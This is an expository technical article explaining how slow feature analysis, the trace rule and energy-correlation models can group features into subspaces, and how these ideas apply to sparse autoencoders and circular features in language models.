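# Temporal coherence and slowness as criteria for grouping features into subspaces

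## Features, subspaces and the information in time

Temporal coherence is the statistical dependence of a signal on its own recent past. The related idea of slowness describes how little a signal of fixed variance changes, on average, from one moment to the next. Both ideas entered computational neuroscience around 1990, as a proposal about how a brain could learn to recognise things that move, turn or change their appearance. The light falling on the retina changes from instant to instant, while a face or a cup stays in view for seconds. A learning rule that favours persistent signals may therefore learn signals that represent faces and cups.

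A narrower use of the same idea is to group features. Individual signals in a representation may change quickly while the total activity of a set of them stays steady, and several models treat this pattern as a sign that the set belongs together. Those models were developed on video. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study what a neural network's internal activity means, have applied temporal criteria to language models, using word order in place of frame order. It is an open question whether the grouping criterion also works for language.

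### Components, features and the grouping problem

Here, a representation is a vector *x* of numbers, such as the brightnesses of the pixels in a small patch of video, the firing rates of some neurons, or the activations in one layer of a network. A direction is another vector *w* of the same length, and a component is the activity of *x* along that direction, the weighted sum *y* = *w*·*x*. For example, Hurri and Hyvärinen, in *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, write the output of visual filter *k* at time *t* as a weighted sum over the pixels of the current frame.

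A feature is a property of the input that the representation carries. Many features need only one number, so a single direction can hold each of them, but others need more. For example, a compass heading measured in degrees jumps between 359° and 1°, even though the two headings are almost the same. Using the cosine and sine of the heading as coordinates removes the jump by placing all headings on a circle. Both coordinates are needed, because different headings can share a cosine, as 60° and 300° do.

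Any two numbers can be plotted as a point in a plane, so having two coordinates is little evidence that a feature is inherently two-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. It suggests the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, with one coordinate per breed, as an example of parts that never occur together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. The compass heading is irreducible because, however one rotates the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values, and both coordinates are nonzero at nearly every heading. Below, "multidimensional feature"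 means an irreducible feature with several dimensions, and its subspace, or group, is the set of directions that together carry it.

Many standard methods for analysing a representation return a list of single directions, with nothing to indicate that, say, directions 17 and 4,052 are the two coordinates of one angle. Ordinary correlation does not reveal the pairing, because the cosine and sine of a heading are uncorrelated when all headings are equally common.

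Correlations between squared activities are a better guide to grouping, but a limited one. The energy of a component is the square of its activity, and the energy of a subspace is the sum of the squares over its directions. Suppose a circular feature is present a fraction *p* of the time, always at the same strength, with every angle equally likely. The correlation between the energies of its two coordinates is then (1 − 2*p*)/(3 − 2*p*). This is close to one third for a rare feature, zero for one present half the time, and −1 for one always present, because the two squares then have a constant sum. So a positive energy correlation at a single moment mostly reflects the two coordinates switching on and off together, and a pair that does form a circle can fail to show it.

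### A moving edge

Time adds information that a single moment lacks, and the standard example comes from the visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel, who first mapped the responses of cells there in the 1950s, distinguished simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at a particular orientation and place, and is usually modelled as a linear filter with alternating bright and dark stripes. The filter's output is large and positive when the image lines up with the stripes, large and negative when bright and dark swap, and near zero in between. Real cells cannot fire at negative rates, so modellers often use two cells, one for positive outputs and one for negative. A complex cell is also selective for orientation, but it tolerates small shifts of the edge and reversals of its contrast. The classic model of a complex cell takes two filters that differ only by a quarter-cycle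 shift of their stripes, squares both outputs and adds them.

Let a pattern drift across such a pair, an eighth of a cycle per video frame:

| Frame | Filter A | Filter B | A² + B² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Filter A's output falls from its maximum through zero to its minimum in four frames, while the sum stays constant. The sum is exactly constant only for stripes that match the filters. With a single edge, it rises as the edge enters the window, stays fairly high while the edge crosses, and falls as it leaves. Even then, the sum is steadier than the individual filter outputs.

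The table also shows why comparing different moments can help. Within any one frame, the energy of A is high when that of B is low, and vice versa. But the energy of A equals the energy of B two frames earlier (0 at frame 2, 0.5 at frame 3 and 1 at frame 4). The number of frames between two measurements is called the lag. Natural video mixes many speeds, so no single lag gives an exact match, but energies at different moments are still related on average. Hurri and Hyvärinen use this relationship in a model where the magnitude of each filter's output depends on the recent magnitudes of all the filters, while the signs are random. The signed outputs are then uncorrelated, and the dependence between magnitudes determines which filters are neighbours.

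The energy of the pair of filters tracks how strongly an edge of this orientation is present, and the angle in the plane of A and B tracks where it lies. Chris Olah makes the same division for language models in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He separates two claims that researchers had combined under the name "linear representation": that features are one-dimensional, and that features add to one another and grow in intensity by scaling. A circular feature violates only the first claim. Its distance from zero gives its intensity, and its meaning changes as it moves around the circle. If that picture is right, looking for groups whose energy persists assumes that intensity lasts longer than content. This is a good assumption for edges, which stay in the window longer than they stay in one place, but it needs checking case by case for the features of a language model.

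### Token positions in place of frames

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) studies Pythia-160m, where this vector has 768 numbers, and Gemma 2 2B, where it has 2,304.

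Time here means token position. A component is the activity along one direction of the residual stream at a chosen layer. Its history is the sequence of its values over successive tokens, and a lag of five means five tokens back. Layer order does not count as time.

The analogy between video and text is loose. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other because physical objects have inertia. Neighbouring tokens can be as different as "the" and "mitochondria", and what persists across them is more abstract, such as the subject, the speaker, the language, or the fact that a sentence still lacks its verb. Some of the similarity between positions also comes from the network carrying information forward, since a transformer computes the vector at each position partly from the vectors at earlier ones. Video has no counterpart to this at the level of pixels.

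The usual tool for finding directions in the residual stream is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Each unit in the list is a latent, and the direction it contributes is its decoder direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting or penalising the number of active latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents, of which about 20 are active on a typical token.

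An SAE can spread a single multidimensional feature over many latents, which then have to be grouped. Engels and colleagues argue that if an SAE had just two latents for a two-dimensional feature, both would have to be active to reconstruct it, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the SAE instead scatters many latents around the plane and uses few at a time. To recover the plane after training, they cluster the decoder directions by the angles between them, reconstruct the activations from one cluster at a time, and examine the result. Among other things, they found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. The clustering does not use the order of the tokens.

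Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Priors in Time* that if an SAE can activate at most as many latents as the local dimension of the data, it can only reach low reconstruction error by using different sets of latents for some points that lie right next to each other. They illustrate this with a short dialogue that runs through a week from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday, where the SAE would split a smooth structure into disjoint pieces.

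The standard SAE objective ignores token order. The loss is a sum of separate terms, one per token position. In probabilistic terms, this amounts to assuming that the latents at different positions are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Shuffling the token activations in the training set would therefore leave the objective unchanged. A trained SAE can still have latents that stay active for a whole paragraph, because the activations it receives already contain context, but training makes no use of the order of those activations. Temporal methods try to use whatever information about grouping that order contains.

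### Timescale, co-activity and joint coding

Finding two components that behave alike over time could support any of three conclusions, which papers in this area tend to conflate.

The weakest conclusion is that the two components have the same timescale, meaning they change at the same rate. In an example from Bhalla and colleagues, a feature for "discussion of plant biology" should remain active throughout a sentence explaining photosynthesis, while features for plural nouns or a capitalised first word appear on single tokens. The plural-noun and capitalisation features are both fast but have little else in common. Two slow features may likewise belong to different documents and never be active together.

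There is also a mathematical reason for caution, which Hyvärinen sets out in *Activity bubbles and natural image sequences*. If two independent signals have equal variance and the same correlation with their own past, mixing them with weights *a* and *b* such that *a*² + *b*² = 1 gives a signal with that same variance and correlation. A linear measure of slowness therefore cannot distinguish the original directions from such mixtures, or show that the two belong in one group. Hyvärinen concludes that nonlinear measures, such as correlations between squares, are necessary.

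Correlated squares support a stronger conclusion, that the components are active together. This property is different from persistence, and either can occur without the other. Hyvärinen illustrates this with four grids of activity, with filters along one side and time along the other. In one, the activity is scattered at random. In another, neighbouring filters are active together but only for an instant. In a third, single filters stay active for a while without their neighbours. In the last, neighbouring filters stay active together for a while, forming what he calls bubbles.

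Features that are active together do not necessarily encode one thing. In the photosynthesis sentence, a feature for plant biology and a feature for scientific explanation would both be active throughout, but a gardening column could activate only the first and a physics lecture only the second. These features form a topic group, meaning latents that fire near each other because they concern one subject. A shared scale factor has the same effect. Brighter light raises the contrast in a patch of video, which raises the energy of every filter covering that patch, whatever its orientation.

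For interpretability, the important conclusion is that the two components jointly encode one feature, so their values together carry information that neither carries alone. Olah asks what distinguishes this from a collection of one-dimensional features that happen to occur together, and suggests continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single continuous feature. He offers this tentatively, in notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting, but continuity captures something that the formal definition misses. Suppose two unrelated signals are scaled by the same factor, which varies but never reaches zero. They are not statistically independent, because a large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely, and if the underlying signals are Gaussian, no rotation will make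 them independent. Read strictly, the definition of Engels and colleagues counts such a pair as one irreducible feature, which few people would want.

Latents can also belong to one feature without being active together. If an SAE has split a circular weekday feature into separate latents, the Monday and Tuesday latents may never be active on the same token, so a test for simultaneous activity would miss the connection. A test at a lag might detect it, because Tuesday tends to follow Monday within a few dozen tokens, but it would also pick up the topic groups.

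The evidence bears on some of these claims more directly than others. Objectives based on slowness measure timescale, so they score two unrelated slow signals as highly as two related ones. Slow feature analysis, for example, finds the functions of an input that vary least over time. Models of energy correlation provide evidence only of co-activity. Among these works, the most direct evidence for joint coding in language models comes from the geometry of the weekday and month circles and from experiments in which Engels and colleagues intervened on those circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found the circles without using token order.

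## Theory: slow feature analysis and the objectives it is equivalent to

### The trace rule

The first learning rules to use slowness gave a model neuron a short memory of its own recent output. Wiskott (2003) traces them to several papers from the early 1990s, and the underlying idea to a 1989 description by Geoffrey Hinton. The best known of them comes from Földiák's *Learning invariance from transformation sequences* (1991), and researchers now call it the trace rule. It is a variant of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when its input and the neuron's output are active together. The trace rule replaces the neuron's current output *y*(*t*) with a running average ȳ(*t*), the trace:

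ȳ(*t*) = (1 − δ) ȳ(*t* − 1) + δ *y*(*t*)

change in *w* = α ȳ(*t*) (*x*(*t*) − *w*)

Here *x* is the input vector, *w* the vector of connection weights and α a small learning rate. δ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the trace decays. Subtracting *w* keeps the weights from growing without limit and pulls them toward the average input during periods when the trace is high.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and a neuron responds to an edge at position 1 but has no connection yet from position 2. In the first frame the edge is at position 1, so the output is 1 and the trace rises to 0.5. In the next frame the edge is at position 2, so the output is 0. Plain Hebbian learning would change nothing, but the trace is still 0.25, and the connection from position 2 grows in proportion to it. After enough sweeps of the edge, the neuron responds to both positions. The rule links the two images only because one followed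 the other, so they need not share any pixels. If several neurons compete to respond to each input, different sequences tend to go to different neurons, and each neuron ends up with a response that persists as one kind of edge moves.

### The slow feature analysis problem

Földiák proposed a procedure. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, began with the goal and then worked out how to reach it. Slow feature analysis (SFA) takes an input *x*(*t*) with many components and a chosen family of functions, such as all weighted sums or all quadratic polynomials. It looks for functions *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on in that family whose outputs *y*ⱼ(*t*) = *g*ⱼ(*x*(*t*)) have the smallest possible value of

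Δ(*y*) = average over *t* of (*y*(*t* + 1) − *y*(*t*))²

while each output has zero mean, has unit variance, and is uncorrelated with all the outputs found before it.

Without the variance constraint, Δ could be reduced by shrinking the output, since halving a signal cuts Δ to a quarter. The zero-mean constraint rules out a constant output of 1, which has a mean square of 1 and a Δ of zero. Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, show that dropping this constraint adds that constant as the first solution and leaves the other solutions unchanged, provided the function family can produce a constant. The decorrelation constraint stops the second output from being a copy of the first.

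Each function *g* is also restricted to the current input. Sprekeler, Michaelis and Wiskott (2007) point out in *Slowness* that otherwise a filter that averages over time would turn any input into a slow output without detecting anything slow in it.

For an output of unit variance, Δ equals 2(1 − *c*), where *c* is the correlation between the output and itself one frame later. So Δ ranges from 0 to 4, and is 2 for white noise and 4 for a signal that flips sign at every frame.

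### Solving for the slowest signals

For weighted sums, *y* = *w*·*x*, the problem has an exact solution. Let *C* be the covariance matrix of the input and *D* the covariance matrix of its frame-to-frame changes. Then Δ(*y*) = *w*ᵀ*Dw*, and the variance of *y* is *w*ᵀ*Cw*. Minimising the first while holding the second at 1 means finding where the gradient of *w*ᵀ*Dw* − λ(*w*ᵀ*Cw* − 1) vanishes, which gives

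*Dw* = λ*Cw*

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by *w*ᵀ shows that λ is the Δ of that solution, so the smallest eigenvalue belongs to the slowest output. Outputs with different eigenvalues are uncorrelated. Because *C* and *D* are symmetric, *w*ᵢᵀ*Dw*ⱼ equals both λᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ*Cw*ⱼ and λⱼ*w*ᵢᵀ*Cw*ⱼ, which is possible for λᵢ ≠ λⱼ only if the covariance of the two outputs, *w*ᵢᵀ*Cw*ⱼ, is zero.

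An example needs only two signals. Let *s* and *f* have zero mean and unit variance, with no correlation between them at any lag. The slow one, *s*, has a correlation of 0.9 with itself one frame later, and the fast one, *f*, has 0.1, so their Δ values are 0.2 and 1.8. A recording mixes them into *x*₁ = *s* + 2*f* and *x*₂ = *f*. Then

*C* = [5, 2; 2, 1] and *D* = [7.4, 3.6; 3.6, 1.8]

where, for instance, 7.4 is 0.2 + 4 × 1.8. The determinant of *D* − λ*C* is λ² − 2λ + 0.36, which is zero at λ = 0.2 and λ = 1.8. The first eigenvalue belongs to *w* = (1, −2), and the output *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ is exactly *s*.

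Neither recorded signal is slow on its own. Once scaled to unit variance, *x*₁ has a Δ of 1.48. Principal component analysis would not help either, because it ranks directions by variance, and 97% of the variance lies along a direction almost at right angles to (1, −2). The direction that reads *s* out of the input is (1, −2), but *s* enters the input along (1, 0), which is *C* times the first direction. A set of slow filters must therefore be multiplied by *C* to give the subspace that the slow features occupy.

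### How a slow output defines a subspace

Linear SFA returns one direction per output and no groups. Groups appear when the function family contains products. Wiskott and Sejnowski expand the input into a longer list, for example all the *x*ᵢ together with all the products *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and run linear SFA on the list. Every output is then a quadratic function of the original input,

*y* = *x*ᵀ*Hx* + *b*·*x* + constant

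with a symmetric matrix *H*. The eigenvectors of *H* whose eigenvalues are far from zero are the directions on which the quadratic part depends, and together they span a subspace.

The two filters A and B of the drifting pattern have orthogonal unit weight vectors *w*_A and *w*_B. Their summed energy A² + B² corresponds to *H* = *w*_A*w*_Aᵀ + *w*_B*w*_Bᵀ. This matrix has two equal nonzero eigenvalues, and rotating *w*_A and *w*_B together within their plane leaves it unchanged. The output therefore determines the plane but not the axes within it.

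Whether SFA will pick A² + B² depends on the statistics of A and B, as three simple cases show. In the first, a pattern is present half the time, with a 97.5% chance per frame of staying present or staying absent, and it drifts an eighth of a cycle per frame while present. In the second, A and B are unrelated Gaussian signals with the same lag-one correlation as in the first case. In the third, A and B are again unrelated, but a single switch with the same 97.5% persistence turns both on and off. The table gives Δ for each output after scaling to zero mean and unit variance.

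| Output | Drifting pattern | Two unrelated signals | Unrelated signals, shared switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A² + B² | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| A² − B², or AB | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Linear SFA uses only the top row, which does not distinguish the cases. In the drifting case, the summed energy is much slower than the other two quadratic outputs and also slower than the components, as expected for a group whose content changes while its intensity persists. For two unrelated signals, the three quadratic outputs are equally slow. A slower sum does not establish that two signals form such a group, because a shared switch also makes the sum slower than the difference when A and B are otherwise unrelated (last column). The gap is smaller there, but in a real analysis we would not know in advance how large a gap to expect.

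Sprekeler and colleagues note that quadratic SFA on image sequences produces functions with many properties of complex cells. It is hard to scale, however, because an input of *N* numbers has *N*(*N* + 3)/2 linear and quadratic terms, and SFA needs a covariance matrix with that many rows. For the 2,304 numbers of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, that is about 2.7 million rows. One remedy is to stack small steps. In *On the Relation of Slow Feature Analysis and Laplacian Eigenmaps*, Sprekeler (2011) passes four signals at a time through four levels of cubic expansion. This reaches polynomials of degree 81 by solving problems with 34 dimensions each, whereas a direct solution for his two-dimensional input would need 3,403. Wiskott and Sejnowski report that their hierarchical network learned to ignore the position, size, rotation or contrast of one-dimensional objects, depending on the training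 sequences, but that its performance fell when it had to learn several invariances at once.

A family that is too rich has the opposite problem. If the functions can assign any value to any moment, the slowest output is half a cosine wave stretched over the whole recording, the next is a full cosine wave, and so on, whatever the recording contains. Wiskott derived these solutions in 2003, and Seabrook and Wiskott give the discrete-time version. By the same reasoning, SFA overfitted to text would return smooth functions of position in the document.

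### The trace rule and the choice of lags

Several other objectives have the same solutions as SFA under certain assumptions. Sprekeler and colleagues connect SFA to the trace rule by working in the frequency domain. A signal's variance is the sum of its power over all frequencies ν, and the variance of its rate of change is the same sum with each term multiplied by (2πν)². If total power is fixed and the input has no power above a frequency ν_max, minimising the sum of ν² times power is the same as maximising the sum of (ν_max² − ν²) times power. This second sum is the variance of the output after a filter that favours low frequencies. Hebbian learning with a weight vector of fixed length maximises the variance of a linear neuron's output, so Hebbian learning on suitably filtered signals carries out SFA. The filter is used only for learning, and the neuron still responds to the unfiltered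 input.

The trace is also a low-pass filter, but with a different profile, proportional to 1/(γ² + (2πν)²), where ν is frequency and γ is the rate at which the trace decays. At low frequencies this curve is close to a parabola, so Sprekeler and colleagues describe SFA as a quadratic approximation of the trace rule. The argument requires a linear neuron, white inputs (uncorrelated and of equal variance), weights of fixed length, and statistics that are the same forwards and backwards in time. The paper also shows that synapses whose strength changes with the relative timing of spikes could implement the same objective, with timing windows that resemble measured ones.

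SFA maximises the correlation between its output in consecutive frames, while the trace rule maximises a sum of correlations over all lags, with exponentially shrinking weights. Seabrook and Wiskott describe a variant of SFA with that sum as its objective. The two objectives can disagree about which signal is slower. Suppose one signal has correlation 0.8 at lag 1, 0.64 at lag 2 and so on, and another is a very persistent signal plus noise, with correlation 0.7 × 0.99 at lag 1, 0.7 × 0.99² at lag 2 and so on. SFA ranks the first as slower (Δ of 0.40 against 0.61). With δ = 0.1, the trace objective, summed from lag 1, is 2.6 for the first and 5.7 for the second. Features of text may often be of the second kind, since a subject can last for pages while the latents that mark it fire only on some tokens, and SFA with a one-token lag would then underrate their slowness.

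Rolls and Milward (2000) found that VisNet2, a layered model of the visual system, performed better when the trace used only earlier outputs, not the current one. In the linear theory this should make no difference, because the lag-zero term is the output's variance, which the constraint fixes at 1. The improvement presumably comes from properties of the network that the theory leaves out, such as its nonlinear, competing units.

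The assumption that the input has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time is the one most clearly false for text. It also leads SFA to discard useful evidence. The matrix *D* equals 2*C* − (*C*₁ + *C*₁ᵀ), where *C*₁ holds the covariances between the input now and the input one frame later. In the drifting pattern, A has a correlation of about 0.69 with B one frame later, and B has a correlation of about −0.69 with A one frame later. This is good evidence that A and B turn into one another, but the two values cancel in the sum *C*₁ + *C*₁ᵀ. The trace rule keeps this evidence, but Sprekeler and colleagues find that the time-asymmetric part of the input tends to make the weights oscillate instead of settling.

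### Prediction, likelihood and independent sources

Slow signals are easier to predict, and Creutzig and Sprekeler (2008), in *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle*, make the connection exact for a simple case. They use the information bottleneck, a method that compresses a variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Here the neuron compresses the current input *x*(*t*) into an output *y*(*t*) and tries to keep information about the next input, by minimising

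*I*(*x*(*t*); *y*(*t*)) − β *I*(*y*(*t*); *x*(*t* + 1))

where *I* is mutual information and β is the value of a bit about the future relative to the cost of a bit about the present. For Gaussian inputs, a linear map with noise, time-reversible statistics and a single step of prediction, the solution consists of the same eigenvectors as SFA.

Components enter that solution one at a time as β rises. A component whose lag-one correlation is *c* enters when β passes 1/*c*². In the example with *s* and *f*, the slow signal enters at β = 1.23 and the fast one only at β = 100. Creutzig and Sprekeler point out that, because *c* is squared, a signal that reliably flips sign counts as predicting its own future as well as a slow one does. A signal with *c* = −0.9 would enter at the same β as *s*, though SFA would rank it near the bottom. Because the equivalence covers only one time step, it also doesn't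 guarantee the most predictive output when the future depends on more than the present input, as the next word in a text usually does.

SFA also follows from a statistical model. Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, build on earlier work that recovers linear SFA from Gaussian state-space models, among it a 2007 result by Richard Turner and Maneesh Sahani. The model assumes that hidden signals evolve independently, each as *s*ⱼ(*t*) = ρⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t* − 1) plus Gaussian noise, and that the input is a linear mixture of them. Maximum likelihood then asks which mixture makes the observed data most probable. If the recovered signals *y*ⱼ are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the mixing adds no noise, the log-likelihood per frame is a constant plus

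the sum over *j* of ρⱼ*c*ⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ²)

where *c*ⱼ is the lag-one correlation of *y*ⱼ. The multiplier of *c*ⱼ grows with ρⱼ, so the best solution gives the slowest recoverable signal to the largest ρ, the next slowest to the next, and so on, as SFA does. If two of the ρ values are equal, rotating the two signals into each other leaves the sum unchanged. The model also presupposes that every hidden signal is independent of the others, so it has no way to represent a feature that needs two of them. Schüler and Wiskott relax the linear mixing but do not obtain a full equivalence with nonlinear SFA.

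Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to unmix signals until they are statistically independent. Its second-order form uses only correlations, and requires the outputs to be uncorrelated both at the same moment and at a chosen lag. The outputs given by SFA's eigenvectors meet both conditions. *What Is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?* (Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) shows that the two methods are equivalent for one lag. Researchers use this method at lags longer than one step to find slow motions in simulations of molecules.

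Slowness and independence can still conflict. Blaschke and Berkes observe in *On the relation between slow feature analysis and independent component analysis* that two slow signals are more likely than two fast ones to be statistically dependent. This is partly due to chance. Two unrelated signals that each keep 99% of their value from one token to the next, plus noise, will typically show a correlation of about ±0.3 in a sample of 1,000 tokens, while white noise would show about ±0.03. Unrelated slow components can therefore look like a pair in a short text. In the nonlinear case, the two goals can help each other. According to Blaschke and Wiskott in *Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, independence alone cannot recover sources after an unknown nonlinear transformation, but adding slowness removes the ambiguity.

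### Neighbourhoods and successor states

Sprekeler's comparison with Laplacian eigenmaps changes the picture from signals to maps. Laplacian eigenmaps assign coordinates to data points by linking similar points in a graph and choosing coordinates that differ as little as possible across strong links. Sprekeler shows that SFA solves the same problem if the strength of the link between inputs *x* and *x*′ is

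*p*(*x*, *x*′) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*x*′))

where *p*(*x*, *x*′) is the probability that *x*′ comes directly after *x*. Two inputs are thus neighbours if one follows the other more often than chance would predict, however different they look. The equivalence needs stationary statistics, a great deal of data and a function family rich enough to give each input any output value. With a poorer family, SFA approximates the eigenmap. Contrastive losses, which also pull temporal neighbours together, differ in how they avoid collapse, since they push other pairs apart, whereas SFA relies on its constraints, as *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (2018) explains.

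If sequences rarely cross between two sets of inputs, the slowest outputs are nearly constant within each set. Some researchers have used this to make SFA learn class labels, by ordering the training data so that examples of one class mostly follow one another. Ordinary text is already ordered this way, since nearly every pair of adjacent tokens comes from the same document. The slowest functions of an activation vector should therefore tend to be labels of documents or subjects. Such functions cluster inputs, which is a different task from grouping directions.

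Seabrook and Wiskott extend the comparison to the successor representation, which is used in reinforcement learning to describe each state by the states likely to follow it. If *P* is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, the successor matrix is *M* = 1 + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + …. Its entries are expected future visits, discounted by a factor γ per step, and it has the same eigenvectors as *P*. They prove that when the input is a vector with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, SFA and the successor representation lead to the same eigenvectors, except that SFA averages the forward and backward versions of the process when the two differ.

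This format resembles an SAE with one latent per weekday. Suppose seven such latents fire one at a time, and each step moves to the next or previous day with equal probability. The eigenvalues of *P* are then cos(2π*k*/7), and the Δ values are 0.75, 2.45 and 3.80, each occurring twice. The first two outputs are the cosine and sine of the day's position on a circle, so SFA would recover a two-dimensional feature from latents that are never active together. The result is the same if the days always run forwards, because averaging the forward and backward transition matrices of that process gives the same *P*.

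### What equal eigenvalues determine

The values repeat in this example because no axis through a circular feature can be slower than any other if all its angles behave alike. Creutzig and Sprekeler note more generally that when two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, every linear combination of them is also an eigenvector. The data then determine the plane the two span, but the method's choice of axes within it is arbitrary.

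Hyvärinen's argument about mixtures implies that two unrelated signals that happen to be equally slow also share an eigenvalue, and that the plane they span is just as well defined. A shared eigenvalue is therefore not enough to identify a multidimensional feature.

Near-ties are also very common when a representation has many dimensions. A 2,304-dimensional residual stream has 2,304 eigenvalues between 0 and 4, so neighbouring eigenvalues differ by less than 0.002 on average. Sampling error in Δ is about that size even with a million tokens. Where eigenvalues are closer together than this error, the individual eigenvectors will rotate from one sample to the next, while the space they span stays fairly stable. A search for stable subspaces with unstable axes would therefore find many, most of them collections of components with similar speeds.

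A genuine circle can also lack tied Δ values. Suppose the sequence in the weekday example never passes between Sunday and Monday, and instead stays put half the time when it reaches either day. The Δ values become 0.20, 0.75, 1.55, 2.45, 3.25 and 3.80, with no repeats. The slowest output orders the days from Monday to Sunday, and the second is a quadratic function of the first. Engels and colleagues found the days arranged in a circle in GPT-2, and a language model might keep that arrangement even while processing texts in which no week wraps around. The eigenvalues depend on the order of events in the text, which need not match the geometry inside the model.

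Using several lags can separate some signals that are equally slow over one step, since they may differ over ten. It cannot separate signals whose autocorrelations agree at every lag. For example, if a compass heading is as likely to turn left as right, its cosine and sine have the same autocorrelation and are uncorrelated with each other at every lag. Two unrelated signals can have exactly the same correlations, so linear SFA, second-order ICA and the Gaussian likelihood cannot distinguish them from the heading's cosine and sine. The two cases differ only in their squares, since the heading's squared cosine and sine have a constant sum.

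## Theory: models that group components whose energies persist together

Some models avoid this limit of linear measures by using squares or absolute values. They relate how strongly each component is active to how strongly other components are active in the same video frame or in earlier ones.

### Uncorrelated signals with correlated energies

Suppose each component is the product of a strength and a carrier:

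*y*ᵢ(*t*) = σᵢ(*t*) *z*ᵢ(*t*)

The strength σ is never negative and may change slowly. The carrier *z* has zero mean and unit variance, is a fresh independent draw for every component and every frame, and does not depend on the strengths. For two different components at any lag τ, the average product splits into factors:

E[*y*₁(*t*) *y*₂(*t* − τ)] = E[σ₁(*t*) σ₂(*t* − τ)] × E[*z*₁] × E[*z*₂] = 0

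The result is zero whatever the strengths do, because each carrier averages to zero. The squared carriers average to one instead, so they drop out of the covariance between energies:

cov(*y*₁²(*t*), *y*₂²(*t* − τ)) = cov(σ₁²(*t*), σ₂²(*t* − τ))

Energy covariance therefore measures how the strengths vary together, which linear correlation does not detect. In the extreme case where the carriers are random signs, two components with the same strength have zero correlation but identical energies.

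Carriers that vary in size weaken the energy correlation, because the fluctuations of *z*² add to the variance of each energy. If two components share one strength and have Gaussian carriers, their energy correlation within a frame is *V*/(3*V* + 2*m*²), where *m* and *V* are the mean and variance of σ². This is always below one third. If σ² is 0.2 half the time and 1.8 the other half, a ninefold change, the correlation is only 0.16. An energy correlation of 0.3 may therefore look weak but is close to the maximum for Gaussian carriers with a shared strength.

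### Scoring the persistence of strength

Hurri and Hyvärinen choose a set of filters by maximising

*f*(*W*) = sum over *k* of the average over *t* of *g*(*y*ₖ(*t*)) *g*(*y*ₖ(*t* − Δ*t*))

where the rows of *W* are the filters, Δ*t* is a fixed delay, and *g* is an even, strictly convex function that measures the size of a response. Each output must have unit variance, and different outputs must be uncorrelated, as in slow feature analysis. Hurri and Hyvärinen, in *Simple-Cell-like Receptive Fields Maximize Temporal Coherence in Natural Video*, call this quantity temporal response strength correlation.

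With *g*(*y*) = *y*², the mean of *g* is 1 for every output, so the objective equals the number of filters plus the sum of their lagged energy covariances. The other choice, *g*(*y*) = ln cosh *y*, grows like *y*² for small responses and like |*y*| for large ones, which limits the influence of rare extreme values. An output that reverses its sign at every frame would rank last in slow feature analysis, but it can score as high on this objective as one that keeps its sign.

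This objective can also separate signals that linear slowness cannot. If two independent signals each have unit variance, no linear correlation over time, and lagged energy covariance *c*, then mixing them with weights *a* and *b*, where *a*² + *b*² = 1, gives a signal with lagged energy covariance (*a*⁴ + *b*⁴)*c*. An equal mixture has half the covariance of either original, so maximising the objective recovers the original directions. The objective cannot separate Gaussian signals whose dependence on the past is entirely linear, because products of the two signals add exactly as much covariance as mixing removes, so every mixture scores the same.

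If the two signals share one strength and have Gaussian carriers, mixing them also leaves the score unchanged, because the mixture is the same strength times another Gaussian carrier. Mixing either of them with an unrelated signal would lower the score. The objective then determines the plane the pair spans but not the axes within it, as slow feature analysis does for tied eigenvalues. Because it scores each output separately, though, it doesn't identify the two as belonging together. Hurri and Hyvärinen interpret the objective as fitting a model in which the input is a linear mixture of components whose variances change over time independently of one another.

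### The two-layer magnitude model

Their second model adds the missing dependence. It generates video in three steps, starting with the magnitudes of all components:

|*y*ᵢ(*t*)| = max(0, sum over *j* of *M*(*i*, *j*) |*y*ⱼ(*t* − Δ*t*)| + *n*ᵢ(*t*))

The numbers *n*ᵢ(*t*) are random inputs, independent across components, and the maximum with zero keeps the magnitudes from becoming negative. Each component then receives a plus or minus sign with equal probability. The image patch is a weighted sum of features, *x*(*t*) = *Ay*(*t*), where each column of *A* is one component's feature.

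*M*(*i*, *j*) measures how much the magnitude of component *j* raises the expected magnitude of component *i* one delay later. The diagonal entries describe how long each component's activity lasts. An off-diagonal entry is large when strong activity in one component tends to precede strong activity in another. Hurri and Hyvärinen treat *M* as a table of similarities, so a group is a set of components whose entries for one another are large. For a drifting edge, the two filters in the edge's plane would have large entries for each other, because the edge's energy passes from one to the other.

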